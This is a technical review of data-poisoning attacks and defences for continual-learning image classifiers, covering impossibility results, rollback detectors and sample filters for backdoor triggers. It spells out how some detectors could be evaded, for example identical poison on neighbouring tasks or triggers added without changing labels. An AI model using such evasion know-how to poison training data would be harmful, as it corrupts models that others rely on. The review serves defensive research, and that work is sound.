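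The table has no separate row for infrequent bounded attacks because an unbounded attacker can do everything a bounded one can. Task-to-task verification undoes suspicious updates, while the robust regulariser makes the weights less sensitive to noise. The guarantees for both methods assume linear regression in which all tasks share the same true weights and the attacker alters only the labels. Under frequent, bounded, non-shifted attacks, an ordinary regulariser also converges if its strength increases with each task, but the robust regulariser converges faster.

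The top row matters most for a designer who works with photographs. It includes any supplier who keeps blurring a fixed share of the batches.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Theorem 3.1 is the source of both negative results. It states that there are problem instances, with the same clean distribution in every task, in which no regularisation-based method can be guaranteed to converge under either of two kinds of attack:

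- frequent and shifted attacks;
- frequent, unbounded and non-shifted attacks.

Hu and Duan make a stronger claim in the abstract on the conference's website, where they write that "no defense succeeds when an adversary poisons a linear proportion of tasks" with pattern shifts or unbounded noise in regularisation-based continual learning. The theorem requires only one bad instance, so a defence might still work on others. A model without a guarantee could also still be useful, since its permanent error could be small.

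The proof uses the single-weight model. Each clean task points to the true value $w^*$ plus some noise, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every task. If $m_t$ is the expected error after task $t$, then

$$m_T=\Delta+\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big)(m_0-\Delta)$$

The product is the share of the starting weight that remains after all the updates. If it shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$; otherwise, part of the starting error remains permanently, even without an attack. In the earlier example with $H=3$, one attack moved the weight from 0 to 2.25. If the attacker moves all ten tasks from 1 to 9 in the same way, the weight reaches 8.49.

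In a non-shifted attack, the attacker adds independent random values with mean zero and variance $M$ to every task. Once the starting weight no longer matters, the learner's final weight is a weighted average of $T$ noisy values. The variance of this average is lowest when all the values are weighted equally, in which case the attacker contributes $M/T$. With $M=4$, this contribution falls to 0.04 after 100 tasks, but with $M=T$ it never drops below 1.

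Weighting all tasks equally requires a penalty that grows with every task, $H_t=t-1$. If $H$ stays at 3, the latest task always makes up a quarter of the average, so even ordinary noise never averages out. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the best regulariser for clean linear regression tasks. In the form that Hu and Duan adopt, this regulariser also grows as data accumulate.

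In both parts of the proof, the attacker poisons every task, although the definition of "frequent" also includes an attacker who poisons only one task in ten. Poisoning every task leaves the learner with no clean data for comparison. If the true value is 0 and the attacker adds 1 to every task, the data look exactly as they would if the true value were 1 and there were no attacker. No learner could tell these cases apart, so the difficulty does not come from regularisation.

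An attacker who poisons one task in ten can still defeat a defender who fixes all the penalties in advance. If every task counts equally, the final error is $\Delta/10$. If some tasks count more, the attacker can poison those and do at least as much damage. A defender who chooses the penalty $H_t$ after looking at the data has a better chance, because they can reject a task by making its penalty infinitely stiff, but they must then work out which tasks to reject.

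### Two worlds with the same data

The following example is an illustration and not part of Hu and Duan's proof. Suppose that a learner must estimate one number from 100 tasks. The odd-numbered tasks point to 0 and the even-numbered ones to 1, with no noise. This could have happened in two ways:

- In world A, the true value is 0 and the attacker has moved the even-numbered tasks to 1.
- In world B, the true value is 1 and the attacker has moved the odd-numbered tasks to 0.

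The learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0.2 is off by 0.2 in world A and by 0.8 in world B. The two errors always add up to at least 1, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds. An estimate of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, but it is off by 0.5 in both worlds. More tasks in the same pattern would not reduce that error.

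The attack is frequent and shifted, and it is bounded because each poisoned task moves by only 1. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about a single dataset. If half of the data is fake and resembles the real half except for a shifted mean, nobody can tell which half is real.

### When fewer than half the tasks are poisoned

Now suppose 60 tasks point to 0 and 40 point to 1. If the defender knows that the attacker controls fewer than half the tasks, world B is impossible because it would require 60 poisoned tasks. The median of the 100 values is 0, the correct answer. The average is 0.4, so a regularised learner that accepts every task and weights them equally is still wrong.

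Real tasks contain noise, so clean tasks disagree a little and an attacker can hide among them. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study a learner that receives $m$ examples from each of several sources, a share $\alpha$ of which an attacker controls. It measures how far apart two sources are by finding the candidate model whose average loss differs most between them. It then trains only on sources that are close to at least half of the others. As long as the attacker controls fewer than half, every source that passes must be close to at least one clean source, which limits the harm it can do. If the attacker's sources are fixed in advance and $k$ clean ones remain, the excess risk is at most of order

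$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for common model classes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound falls to zero as the sources get larger. If the number of sources grows instead, the second term remains.

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that some permanent error is unavoidable when $m$ is fixed. For any learner, there is a classification problem and an attacker that push the error above $\alpha/(8m)$ with probability greater than 1 in 20, however many sources there are. Merging all the data is much worse, because the corresponding bound is $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$, which does not shrink as $m$ grows. This bound is about 3% when a fifth of the sources are corrupted.

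*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) contains a version of the two-worlds argument for a dishonest minority. The paper proves that if a share $\epsilon$ of the batches is malicious and each batch has $k$ samples, an error of order $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ remains even with infinitely many batches. For example, if each batch has 500 coin tosses and a fifth of the batches are fake, the formula in the proof implies that an attacker can make a coin that lands heads 49.7% of the time indistinguishable from one that does so 50.3% of the time. Any estimate is therefore off by about 0.3 percentage points for at least one of the coins.

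By Hu and Duan's standard, this would be a failure to converge, just like an error of 0.5 in the two-worlds example, but the two outcomes are very different for the model's owner. A designer who expects a minority of bad tasks should therefore ask for larger tasks and a limit on the final error rather than insist on convergence.

A continual learner can't easily use the method of Konstantinov and colleagues, because it requires all the datasets at once. In the example with one number, counting the zeros and ones would be enough, but a real model would need a much larger record of each task.

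### A vote among models from different periods

One way to keep such a record is to save a separate model for each period. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, train each model only on the data from the latest $n$ periods and predict by a vote of the latest $k$ models. They place no limit on how much data the attacker poisons within a period but assume the attacker cannot backdate it. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau+n-1$ of the models.

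Suppose that nine models, each trained on one month of data, vote on a photograph. Without an attack, seven would choose "wolf" and two "tractor". An attack lasting two months can change at most two votes, so "wolf" still wins by five to four. If each model had trained on three months of data, the same attack could change four votes, and "wolf" would no longer be guaranteed to win. Training each model on more data may make it more accurate, but it also allows the same attack to affect more models.

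The guarantee applies to any input with a large enough margin, even one containing a backdoor trigger. A low excess risk on clean data does not guarantee this. But duration includes every period from the first poisoned one to the last, so an attack that poisons only months 1 and 60 has a duration of 60, even though Hu and Duan would call it infrequent.

Voting also requires each period to cover mostly the same classes. In the class-incremental CIFAR-100 example, with one model per task, only one of the ten models would have been trained on bears, and the other nine could outvote it.

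### Replay and trusted data

Theorem 3.1 does not formally apply to replay, and Hu and Duan leave the theory of replay to future work. They tested iCaRL, a replay learner that stores a few images of each class. It did better than EWC when the attacker shifted 10 of 100 tasks, which they credit to the clean images in its memory. Under frequent non-shifted attacks, it did significantly worse than the regularisation-based methods, which they attribute to its lack of a penalty on changing the weights.

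Replay can help a learner compare new data with old data, but it cannot solve the two-worlds problem, because a buffer filled from the same 100 tasks would contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. The learner needs data that the attacker could not have tampered with. In the example, a single verified task would be enough to determine which world is real.

Charikar and colleagues describe semi-verified learning, in which the learner first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is approximately right. It then uses a few verified examples to choose among them. Charikar and colleagues expect that a list of $m$ answers requires on the order of $\log m$ verified examples. The method can work even when most of the data is bad, as long as a known minimum share is genuine.

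The chosen answer can be no better than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier methods produced only rough lists, which left semi-verified learners with large errors, and studies how to make the lists more accurate.

Theorem 3.1 does not rule out defences that use verified data, because Hu and Duan's defender sees only the current, possibly poisoned dataset. In continual learning, however, the verified examples must be relevant to the task being learned. For example, trusted photographs of bears and bicycles would not show whether photographs of wolves in the next dataset had been mislabelled.

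### What identical tasks leave out

Hu and Duan prove Theorem 3.1 for tasks that all have the same clean distribution, and argue that the result also precludes convergence when tasks differ. Their argument is correct if it means that no method can have a guarantee for every possible sequence, since some sequences consist of identical tasks. But the theorem does not show that every sequence of different tasks is impossible to defend.

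In the proof, the clean tasks never change, and the attacker shifts every task by the same amount. A defender who knew that all the tasks should be alike would be suspicious of any marked difference between two of them, and the uniform shift avoids creating one. The informal explanation of the result is that a learner cannot distinguish a malicious shift from a legitimate change of task. That is a real difficulty when a task with bears and bicycles is followed by one with wolves and tractors, but the proof does not depend on it.

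The assumption that tasks are similar matters more for the positive results. A proof that a defence works on similar tasks does not show that it works on different ones, where honest data may also produce a large update. Hu and Duan's image experiments do not test it on different tasks, because they shuffled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 before dividing them into 100 tasks of 500, so every task had roughly the same mix of classes.

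## Detecting a poisoned task and rolling the model back

To check a whole task for poisoning, an owner can save the model's weights, train on the task as usual, and compute a score from how training changed the model. If the score is below a threshold, the owner keeps the new weights. Otherwise the owner restores the saved weights, which is called a rollback, and goes on to the next task.

A rollback removes every effect of the rejected task, including unnoticed ones. It requires storage for a second copy of the weights. With EWC, the owner must also restore the old penalty matrix $H$, because poisoned data may have changed it.

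The hard part of detecting a poisoned task is choosing how to score it. Pawlak and colleagues measure how much the network's responses to the new images change during training, while Hu and Duan compare the last two weight updates.

### Poisoning one task with ordinary corruptions

The attacker studied by Pawlak and colleagues sees only one task and cannot tailor the poison to the model, so the attacks use standard image corruptions, each available in five strengths. The main experiments split CIFAR-100 into six tasks, the first with 50 classes and the others with ten each, and poison task 4. There are four attacks:

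- BASE applies one corruption to every image in the task.
- BAIT applies one corruption to every image in half of the classes.
- MULTIBASE divides all the classes among five corruptions: blur, noise, altered contrast, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.
- MULTIBAIT does the same with half of the classes.

BAIT gives the network a shortcut. If the wolves are blurred and the tractors are sharp, the network can separate them without learning what either looks like.

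The table shows LwF's final accuracy (%) on clean test images. BASE and BAIT used Gaussian blur. The figures for tasks 1–3 under BASE, BAIT and MULTIBAIT are calculated from the other columns.

| Attack on task 4 | Tasks 1–3 | Task 4 | Tasks 5–6 | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| BASE | 17.3 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| BAIT | 23.5 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 39.9 |
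| MULTIBASE | 27.4 | 28.7 | 66.1 | 40.5 |
| MULTIBAIT | 27.1 | 47.3 | 65.3 | 43.2 |

BASE lowered accuracy on the first three tasks by an average of 13 points each, although the attacker never touched their data. BAIT did less harm to those tasks but more to later ones. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that learning a shortcut makes it harder for a network to learn new classes properly. They call BAIT the stronger attack, even though it alters half as many images. That is true for later tasks. It is also true overall on CIFAR-10, where BAIT lowered LwF's average accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%, while BASE lowered it only to 57.8%. With blur on CIFAR-100, however, BASE did slightly more damage in total.

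Training on all the tasks at once confines the damage to the poisoned task. BASE lowered the average accuracy of a jointly trained network from 68.1% to 57.4%, about as large a drop as with LwF. Almost all of the loss was in task 4, where accuracy fell from 71.3% to 1.0%, whereas with LwF about two thirds of the loss was in tasks 1–3. The jointly trained network probably learned to identify task 4's ten classes by blur, and so assigned sharp images of them to other classes. The other tasks were safe because their clean images were in the same training set.

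EWC lost only 1 to 3 points on average on CIFAR-100, but it scored just 18% on tasks 1–3 even without an attack. Learning without Memorizing, a closer relative of LwF, lost 9.3 points under both BASE and BAIT. The attacks also worked on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, BASE lowered LwF's average from 41.3% to 29.7%.

A stronger LwF penalty shifts damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 10, BAIT's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, while its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. A learner with a weak penalty has probably already forgotten much of the earlier material, which leaves less for an attack to damage.

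The attacker has to corrupt nearly every image in a class. When half of the classes were attacked, blurring 80% of their images did much less harm than blurring all of them, presumably because the network could still learn what an ordinary wolf looks like from the remaining sharp images. A model's owner might therefore weaken the attack by buying a fifth of the images in each class from a second supplier, though nobody seems to have tested this.

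Because the validation images came from the same corrupted delivery, the damage showed only on clean test images. Immediately after training on task 4, LwF scored 78.9% on that task's clean test images in the run without an attack, 64.4% after BASE and 52.2% after BAIT. Validation and test accuracy were almost equal in the run without an attack. An owner who could independently photograph a few hundred wolves and tractors would therefore have a good chance of noticing the blur.

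### The angle test

Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector for owners who have no such photographs. It works as follows:

1. Run the new task's images through the network as it was before training on them. For each layer, average the activations, which are the numbers that the layer outputs.
2. Do the same with the network as it is after training.
3. For each layer, measure the distance between the two averages.
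4. Add up the distances layer by layer and plot the running total.
5. Draw a straight line from the first point of the plot to the last. Its angle to the horizontal, $\beta$, is the score.

To set the threshold $\alpha$, the owner trains several times on an early task known to be clean, with a different random seed each time, and records the angle from each run. The simplest choice of $\alpha$ is the largest of these angles. The owner rejects any later task for which $\beta>\alpha$.

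In an invented example with four layers, a clean task has distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total rises from 0.2 to 1.4, or by 1.2 over three steps, so the angle is $\arctan(0.4)$, about 22 degrees. For a blurred task with distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the total rises by 2.4 and the angle is about 39 degrees. A threshold of 25 degrees would separate the two tasks.

The geometry is less important than it looks. If $v_l$ is the distance at layer $l$ and there are $L$ layers, then

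$$\tan\beta=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}v_l$$

The angle therefore depends only on the average distance over all layers except the first. The test rejects a task if it changed the network's responses more than the known clean task did. (The paper calls these distances task vectors, a term that usually means differences between weights.)

The test needs a clean reference task, because a poisoned one would set the threshold too high. The reference should also resemble the later tasks, so Pawlak and colleagues used task 2 rather than task 1, which has five times as many classes as the others. A clean task that is very different from the reference may still exceed the threshold, and the detector cannot distinguish it from a poisoned one.

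### How many rejected tasks would be clean

With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector classified 92.3% of tasks correctly in the BASE test and caught 80% of the attacks. In the BAIT test, it classified 86.2% of tasks correctly and caught 60% of the attacks.

The results in Pawlak and colleagues' appendix fit a test set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. Accepting every task in such a set would score 69%, so the detector's 92.3% accuracy is much better. If it classified 44 clean and 16 poisoned tasks correctly, it got 60 out of 65 right, which is 92.3%. The same counts reproduce the reported accuracy on clean tasks and the F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. However, Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, which doesn't fit these results. With that split, a detector could score 92% by accepting every task, without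 catching any attacks.

Poisoned tasks would be rarer in practice. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that are poisoned, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean tasks that it rejects by mistake. The share of rejected tasks that are actually clean is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f+qr}$$

The next table gives the counts consistent with the appendix at four thresholds. The last two columns show the formula's results for a stream in which 8% of tasks are poisoned.

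| Threshold, from the clean task's angles | False alarms (of 45) | BASE caught (of 20) | BAIT caught (of 20) | Rejected tasks that are clean, BASE | Rejected tasks that are clean, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 1 | 16 | 12 | 24% | 30% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 17 | 14 | 23% | 27% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 4 | 19 | 14 | 52% | 59% |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 19 | 16 | 71% | 74% |

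At the first threshold, one of the 17 tasks rejected in the test with BASE was clean, as was one of the 13 rejected with BAIT. In the more realistic stream, about a quarter of the rejected tasks would be clean. The lowest threshold catches three more of the 20 BASE attacks than the highest, but most of the tasks it rejects would be clean.

These estimates are rough because they rest on a single false alarm. One error in 45 is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 12%, and at that rate more than 60% of the tasks rejected in the BASE case would be clean. Every poisoned task also came fourth in the sequence and was attacked with blur. Pawlak and colleagues chose their recommended threshold, the 90th percentile, by comparing thresholds on these same tasks, so it may do a little worse on new ones.

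### What a skipped task costs

Pawlak and colleagues evaluate the detector's verdicts but not the accuracy of the model after a rollback. Their figures allow an estimate. Suppose that the skipped task scores zero, since the model never learns its classes, and that the other tasks do as well as in the clean run. For LwF on CIFAR-100, the average over six tasks is then

$$\frac{3\times30.6+0+2\times69.7}{6}=38.5$$

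The same calculation for the other datasets gives this comparison, in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | BASE accepted | BAIT accepted | Task skipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.3 | 29.7 | 35.1 | 33.5 |

By this measure, rejecting a poisoned task is better than accepting it in only two of the six cases. A model trained on blurred images of wolves still recognises many sharp ones, but it would recognise none if it had never trained on wolves.

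The average over tasks understates the benefit on CIFAR-100 because it weights the first task, which has 50 classes, the same as a task with ten. Rollback protects tasks 1–3, which contain 70 of the 100 classes. If accuracy on each of these three tasks equaled their average, the model would classify about 35% of all test images correctly after a rollback and 30% after accepting BASE. The estimate may also be too low because a model that skips a task trains one fewer time, so it probably forgets less, and it has fewer classes to confuse.

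The case for rollback is clearer if the owner cares mainly about existing abilities. Average accuracy on the five unpoisoned tasks is about 46% with a rollback and 38% if the owner accepts BASE.

If a false alarm leads the owner to skip a clean task on CIFAR-100, the six-task average accuracy falls from 48.8% to 38.5%, while skipping a task poisoned with BASE changes it by less than one point. The owner should therefore respond to a rejection by obtaining new data for the same classes. If the new data is clean, the average should return to roughly 48.8%, and the owner would lose time and money to a false alarm but little accuracy.

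BASE reduced accuracy on task 4 to zero for a replay learner that kept 2,000 old images, and left accuracy on the other tasks almost unchanged. Skipping task 4 would not have lowered that learner's accuracy, and would have kept the blurred images out of its buffer.

### Comparing each task with the one before

A detector that looks at a single update can flag the wrong task. In the single-weight model with $H=3$, suppose that clean tasks point to 1 and that three poisoned tasks pointing to 9 have gone undetected. They move the weight from 1 to about 5.6, and the next clean task pulls it back by 1.16. An owner who rejects every update larger than 1 mistakes this repair for an attack and rolls it back. Every later clean task produces the same update and is also rejected, so the weight stays at about 5.6.

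Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma: a large update may come from a malicious task that damages a good model or from a clean task that repairs a damaged one. Their solution, task-to-task verification, combines the last two updates in such a way that everything before them cancels out. The score is

$$d_t=\big\|D^1_t(w_t-w_{t-1})-D^2_t(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big\|$$

The defender computes the matrices $D^1_t$ and $D^2_t$ from the penalties and from the second derivatives of the two tasks' losses.

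The single-weight model makes the formula easier to understand. There, $D^1_t=1+H_t$ and $D^2_t=H_{t-1}$. Let $y_t$ be the value to which the data of task $t$ point, including any poison. Each update moves the weight by $(y_t-w_{t-1})/(1+H_t)$, and substituting this into the score gives

$$d_t=|y_t-y_{t-1}|$$

The score no longer depends on the old weight $w_{t-2}$. Whatever the penalties, it is the distance between the values the last two tasks point to. In the example, two clean tasks after the attack score 0 even though both updates are large, so the model can recover. A task pointing to 9 that follows one pointing to 1 scores 8.

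When a model has many weights, a task's data may carry no information about some of them. The score then compares the two tasks only along the directions in weight space that both datasets carry information about. The cancellation is exact for losses that are at most quadratic, such as the squared error of a linear model, and approximate for neural networks.

When the score is high, either of two tasks could be poisoned, and the defender can't tell which. Hu and Duan therefore discard both and restore the weights $w_{t-2}$. If attacks are isolated, the defender also discards a clean task each time it catches a poisoned one.

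The method must store models and matrices from the last three steps, a total of $3p^2+2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. A linear classifier with 768 inputs and 100 classes has 76,800 weights, so the matrices would take up about 71 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping only their diagonal entries reduces the total to about 1.5 megabytes but makes the score less exact. Hu and Duan use this approximation for the network they train on CIFAR-10.

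### Setting the threshold

The defender can flag a task whose score is far above recent scores. Hu and Duan set the threshold at 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This threshold adjusts to how much honest tasks usually differ in a given stream, but a patient attacker could raise the average with a series of smaller changes.

For the proof, they use a fixed formula instead. Lemma 4.3 gives a threshold $\theta_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, no pair of clean tasks in the entire sequence exceeds it. In the single-weight model it is

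$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2T}{\epsilon}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each clean task and $T$ is the number of tasks. The lemma makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, so the threshold is very high. With 100 tasks, $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, it is about 63. An attacker could shift a task by 60 times the usual noise and go undetected. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of about 5 would keep the same promise, and Hu and Duan prove a tighter version of the lemma for noise in which extreme values are rare.

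The defender must know $\sigma$ to use either version. The guarantee also holds only if all tasks share the same true weights. When honest tasks have different true weights, the difference adds to the score just as an attack does.

### What Theorem 4.4 guarantees

Theorem 4.4 concerns an attacker who poisons $K$ tasks out of $T$, where $K$ stays fixed as $T$ grows. With the threshold above and a penalty that grows as data accumulate, the expected squared error of the final weights is of order

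$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

The theorem assumes linear regression with the same true weights across tasks and poisoned labels. It also requires a fixed fraction of the tasks to carry information about every weight, because otherwise the model would fail to converge even without an attack.

If the defender detects an attack, rollback removes its effect, and losing a few tasks out of many does not change the rate of convergence. An undetected attack must stay below the threshold, which limits the shift to the order of $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$. That limit grows with $T$, but the growing penalty gives each task only about $1/T$ of the total weight. Each undetected attack therefore moves the final weights by about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$, and $K$ of them move the weights $K$ times as far. Squaring this gives the bound.

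The guarantee becomes useful only after very many tasks. In the single-weight model with $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, ten attacks among 100 tasks give a bound of 20, compared with an error of about 0.01 on clean data. With the same ten attacks among 10,000 tasks, the bound is 0.2. If the number of attacks doubles, it takes four times as many tasks to reach the same bound.

Detection matters when the attacker's budget $M$ grows faster than $T$, since a single very large shift could otherwise ruin the final model. If $M$ grows only in proportion to $T$, each shift is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the growing penalty alone reduces the effect of $K$ such shifts to order $K^2/T$.

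The simplified score $|y_t-y_{t-1}|$ also reveals a weakness, because two neighbouring tasks with the same poison look alike. Suppose an attacker shifts tasks 1, 2 and 3 by the same large amount $\Delta$. The scores at tasks 2 and 3 are close to zero. Task 4 is clean, so its score is about $\Delta$, and the defender discards tasks 3 and 4. The first two poisoned tasks remain in the model and leave a final error of about $2\Delta/T$. If $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $T$, this error does not shrink as $T$ grows, although the attacker poisoned only three tasks. The proof of Theorem 4.4 bounds what one poisoned task adds to the score but appears not to cover attacks on neighbouring tasks that cancel each other out.

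An owner who has verified the first task can rule out this sequence but not every version of it. Hu and Duan's algorithm, as written, cannot score the task immediately after a rejection because it has just deleted one of the models it needs to do so. A supplier could use that gap to get some bad batches accepted by delivering several identical ones in a row.

### Ten poisoned tasks in a hundred

Hu and Duan tested the method on their 100 shuffled CIFAR-100 tasks and on CIFAR-10, divided in the same way. The attacker poisoned ten tasks in each dataset. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier, using 768 features that a frozen pretrained network extracted from each image. The attacker added 10 to every one of these features in the poisoned tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

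The detector found all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without an attack, whereas iCaRL, a replay learner, and EWC without the detector both improved more slowly. The attacks produced clear peaks in the score but were hard to see in the accuracy curve, which stayed fairly stable.

The CIFAR-100 attack shifted all 768 features by 10, so comparing the average features of two tasks would probably have exposed it without any training. The attacker also needed access to the features, which an outside supplier of photographs would not normally have. The experiment does not test Theorem 4.4 directly, because the theorem covers poisoned labels and this attacker altered the inputs.

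Skipping tasks did little harm in this experiment, because losing even 20 of the 100 shuffled tasks would leave about 80% of the images of every class. The published algorithm goes back two tasks, whereas the procedure in the appendix restores the weights from just before the current task. If the experiments used the appendix's procedure, they discarded fewer clean tasks than the published algorithm would.

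### Choosing between the two detectors

More importantly, the two detectors suit different kinds of stream. Hu and Duan's detector compares neighbouring tasks, which works well when clean tasks resemble each other, as with monthly deliveries of the same kinds of photographs. In a class-incremental stream, each clean task differs from the last, and the experiments do not show whether the detector can detect an attack despite that difference.

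Pawlak and colleagues tested their detector on tasks with different classes. It compares the amount of change each task causes, rather than comparing the tasks' classes directly. This is the better-supported choice for a stream of new classes if the owner has a trusted early task and can replace whatever the detector rejects. But the detector evaluates one update at a time, so it may reject clean tasks that would repair an earlier, undetected attack. The experiments did not examine this because their attacker poisons only one task.

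| | Angle test | Task-to-task verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Change in the network's responses during one task | Disagreement between two neighbouring tasks |
| What the owner needs | One clean reference task, and several training runs on it | The penalties and second derivatives of recent tasks |
| Tasks lost per rejection | One | Two |
| Evidence | 60–80% of blurred tasks caught at the simplest threshold | All attacks caught in two tests with similar tasks; a proof for linear regression |
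| Likely blind spot | A clean task that repairs earlier damage | Identical attacks on neighbouring tasks |

The detection rates in the table are not comparable, because blur is a much less conspicuous attack than adding 10 to every feature. Neither paper tests its detector on the other's attack.

Both detectors work only if the poison changes the model by an unusual amount. An attacker who corrupts a whole delivery will probably cause such a change, but one who adds a backdoor to 1% of the images probably won't, because the other 99% would dominate both the average activations and the weight update. Neither paper reports a test on a backdoor. The owner has to look for the poisoned samples inside the task to catch this kind of attack.

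## Filtering poisoned samples within a task

If an attacker puts a trigger on 5% of a task's images, the other 95% are still fit for training. A sample filter tries to remove only the poisoned images, whereas a rollback would lose the clean ones too. Lin and colleagues built such a filter into their dynamic-expansion learner, which adds a separate expert for each task on top of a frozen pretrained network. They assume an attacker can change the pixels and labels of a small share of each task's images.

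### From a new delivery to a prediction

The learner processes each task in six steps:

1. It checks the labels. The owner knows which classes the task should contain, so any image labelled as something else becomes a suspect.
2. It clusters each remaining class by the frozen network's features, scaled to length 1. The k-means algorithm places two centres among the images of a class and assigns each image to the nearer one, keeping the total squared distance as small as possible. One of the two groups may join the suspects.
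3. It trains the new expert for five epochs, or passes through the data, on the retained images alone. Lin and colleagues call this the warm-up.
4. It relabels suspects. The most confident of all the experts so far proposes a label for each suspect, and the learner accepts the label if the image is similar enough to a typical image of that class.
5. It trains the expert for one more epoch on the retained and relabelled images together, then freezes it.
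6. It averages the features of each class's images to obtain the class prototype.

At test time, the nearest prototype determines which expert classifies a new image. The method stores no old images. Each expert adds about 0.5 million parameters to a network of 86 million.

### The clustering rule on one CIFAR-100 task

K-means always produces two groups, so the learner needs a rule for deciding whether the split indicates poisoning. It keeps the whole class if the smaller group contains more than 35% of the class's images and the class has at most 1.5 times as many images as the median class in the task. Otherwise, it keeps the more spread-out group and treats the more compact one as suspect, because images sharing a trigger should resemble each other more than ordinary photographs do. Classes with fewer than ten images are always kept whole.

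Suppose a task has 5,000 images split evenly among ten classes, one of which is tractors. The attacker picks 250 images at random, adds the trigger and labels them all as tractors. About 25 of them were tractors already, so the tractor class grows from 500 images to about 725, of which 250 carry the trigger. The other nine classes shrink to about 475 each.

If k-means separates the two kinds of image perfectly, $r$ is 250/725, or 0.345. This is just below the limit of 0.35, so the learner splits the class. The size test also leads to a split by a similarly narrow margin, because the class has 725 images and the threshold is 1.5 times the median, or 712.5. A few k-means errors would push $r$ over the limit, and then only the size test would detect the attack.

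In this example, each test happens to work where the other fails. With a poisoned share $\rho$ of the task, perfect clustering gives $r=10\rho/(1+9\rho)$, which stays below 0.35 until $\rho$ reaches 5.1%. The size test works from 4.8% upward. But an attacker can avoid both tests by adding the trigger without changing any labels. If 200 of the 500 real tractors carry the trigger, which is only 4% of the task, $r$ is 0.4 and the class has its normal size, so the learner keeps every image. The three attacks that Lin and colleagues tested all change labels.

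### How clean images get discarded

The same rule applies to the 475 wolves, none of which carry a trigger. Suppose 310 photographs show a wolf against snow and 165 show wolves elsewhere. K-means may well split them by background. The smaller group's share is then 0.347, so the learner splits the class and marks the more compact group as suspect. If the snow pictures are the more compact group, the learner discards 310 clean images and trains on 165.

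A class that fails the first test therefore loses either at most 35% of its images or at least 65%, depending on which group is more compact. A class with twice as many images as the others always fails the size test, even if it isn't poisoned. Real data deliveries often have such imbalances, while the CIFAR datasets have none.

Lin and colleagues' rule derives from activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed for one-off training in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Chen and colleagues also split each class in two with k-means. In their experiments, clean classes split into groups of roughly equal size, so they suggest flagging a group only if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could have poisoned. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the method as a search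 for small, tight clusters. Lin and colleagues' rule does not require the discarded group to be small.

### Whether poisoned images form a tight cluster

Chen and colleagues found that clustering a model's activations with k-means separated more than 99% of the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Their model had already trained on the poisoned samples and learned to respond to the trigger, whereas Lin and colleagues use a frozen network that has never seen the trigger.

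In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with and without labels. With ordinary training on the labels, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster. When the network learned its features without labels, each poisoned image stayed close to the clean images of its true class. Huang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images cluster together mainly because the network is trained on their false labels.

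A frozen network isn't trained on the attacker's false labels either, so a wolf with a small white square in one corner will probably still have the features of a wolf. The 225 mislabelled images in the tractor class come from nine different classes, so their features may be more spread out than those of the real tractors. If k-means then separates the real tractors from the rest, the rule keeps the mislabelled images and discards the tractors.

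Activation clustering also appears to raise false alarms in other networks that had not trained on planted triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested a version that scores how distinctly a set of images splits into two groups. Many sets of only clean images scored higher than sets that included backdoor samples.

### A gradient test that measures similar features

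The learner can still use suspect samples after relabelling them. Once an expert proposes a label for an image, the learner computes how the loss on that image would change the classifier's weights for the proposed class. It computes the same gradient for the class's average features and compares the two directions. Lin and colleagues call the result the gradient discrepancy. They argue that it shows whether the sample's effect on training is consistent with the class, which the sample's features alone don't show.

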